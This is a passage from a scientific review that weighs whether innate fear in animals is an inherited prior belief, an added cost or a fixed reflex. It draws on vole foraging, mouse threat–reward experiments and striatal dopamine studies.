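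Selection might also favour a risk-averse objective instead of a pessimistic belief. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* compares strategies with the same average fertility and finds that the one with the least variance has the highest evolutionary fitness. For example, a lineage whose members each leave two offspring every year has four descendants per founder after two years. If they each leave three in a good year and one in a bad year, it has only three after one year of each, although the yearly average is still two. Selection may therefore favour an animal that dislikes variance even if its beliefs are accurate.

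### Whether innate fear is a belief, a cost or a reflex

Animals can avoid some dangers they have never encountered. Akiti and colleagues cite looming shapes and predator odours as examples, and interpret the response as a threat value set in advance by evolution. For a Bayes-adaptive agent, the nearest equivalent is an inherited prior. McNamara and colleagues similarly argue that selection fits an animal's behaviour to the range of risks its ancestors faced.

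An animal may inherit a belief that it never updates. *Trust your gut*, a study of foraging, compares a Bayesian learner with several simpler strategies. In one of these, the animal always acts as if food were plentiful with a fixed probability, set at the value selection would favour if the animal couldn't track the food supply. A fixed estimate of danger could work in the same way, reflecting the experience of the species but not what the individual has learned.

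Innate fear could also be an inherited cost, which makes harm count for more than the future it would take away, or makes the cue itself unpleasant. Or it could be a fixed reflex. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Innate fear is | After many safe encounters | When the animal knows the true risk | When the reward for approaching rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prior about danger | Fades | Caution matches the risk | Approaches once the gain justifies the risk |
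| An extra cost of harm | Fades | Too cautious if any risk remains | Approaches, but needs a larger reward |
| A cost attached to the cue | Persists | Too cautious even at zero risk | Approaches, but needs a larger reward |
| A fixed reflex | Persists | Same response whatever the risk | No change |

Much of the evidence counts against caution being a simple reflex. *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod* describes the threat-sensitivity hypothesis, that prey match their defences to the level of risk, and reports support for it in many kinds of animal. In *Foraging under uniform risk from different types of predators*, the smell of weasels reduced how much bank voles ate from 0.62 to 0.46 grams. Greater danger from birds reduced it by about a third, and both dangers together halved it compared with the safest conditions. The voles ate less as the danger increased but did not stop eating,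 as one would expect if they were weighing food against risk. Either a prior or a cost could produce this pattern.

In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025), thirsty mice had to leave their shelter and cross an invisible line to reach water. Crossing the line made a "monster" object move back and forth with a loud noise. The monster never hurt the mice. On the first encounter, every mouse crossed the line, but most then ran back without drinking. Later that day, the mice increasingly turned back before the monster moved.

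Mice did little to avoid a monster that had never moved. After a day with a moving one, they avoided a motionless monster on most trials, so they had learned to treat the sight of it as a sign of danger. Over several days, they became better at getting the water, but they still hurried back to the shelter. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues conclude that the mice overcame the threat while still expecting it.

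The continued hurrying could be a reflex or the result of an extra penalty. It could also be a sensible response to a small remaining risk, since running home takes a mouse little effort, while giving up the water would be a large loss. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter could, for example, give extra water to mice that walked back slowly. A mouse that plans and has little remaining fear would slow down for a small reward, one with a large extra penalty would need a bigger reward, and one with a fixed reflex would keep running.

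The activity of the dopamine neurons resembles an initial estimate that experience can revise. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded strongly to new cues, and that this response declined at a rate that depended on what the cue predicted. Dopamine in another part of the striatum did not respond to a new cue until it had been paired with a reward. However, as in Akiti and colleagues' model, the initial estimate may combine the probability of harm with its severity.

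Comparing populations could show whether the estimate is inherited. Shen and Dayan cite a study in which ground squirrels from a population that lived alongside the predators stayed further from them than squirrels from a population that did not. Either selection or experience could explain this. If young squirrels from both populations grew up without predators and still differed, the difference would more likely be inherited, but what they inherited could be a prior, a penalty or a reflex.

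The predictions in the table are also harder to tell apart if an animal inherits a very strong prior. Suppose evolution gave it a prior equivalent to having seen 1,000 attacks in 10,000 encounters. After 500 safe encounters, its estimate of the risk of attack would fall only from 10% to about 9.5%. No experiment within the animal's lifetime could distinguish this belief from a fear that never fades, although the animal's response would still depend on the reward.

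A reflex may also be a stored result of planning. Shen and Dayan suggest that animals may have faced many mixtures of danger and reward, over their lifetimes and over evolution, and so developed fast, instinctive responses that resemble a planner's choices. These responses would be like a policy trained across many worlds, with ancestral environments as the training set. They would suit familiar kinds of danger but could fail when the rules changed. If running to the nest began to cause the air puffs, an animal acting on a stored response would keep running even though a planner that had learned of the change would stay where it was.
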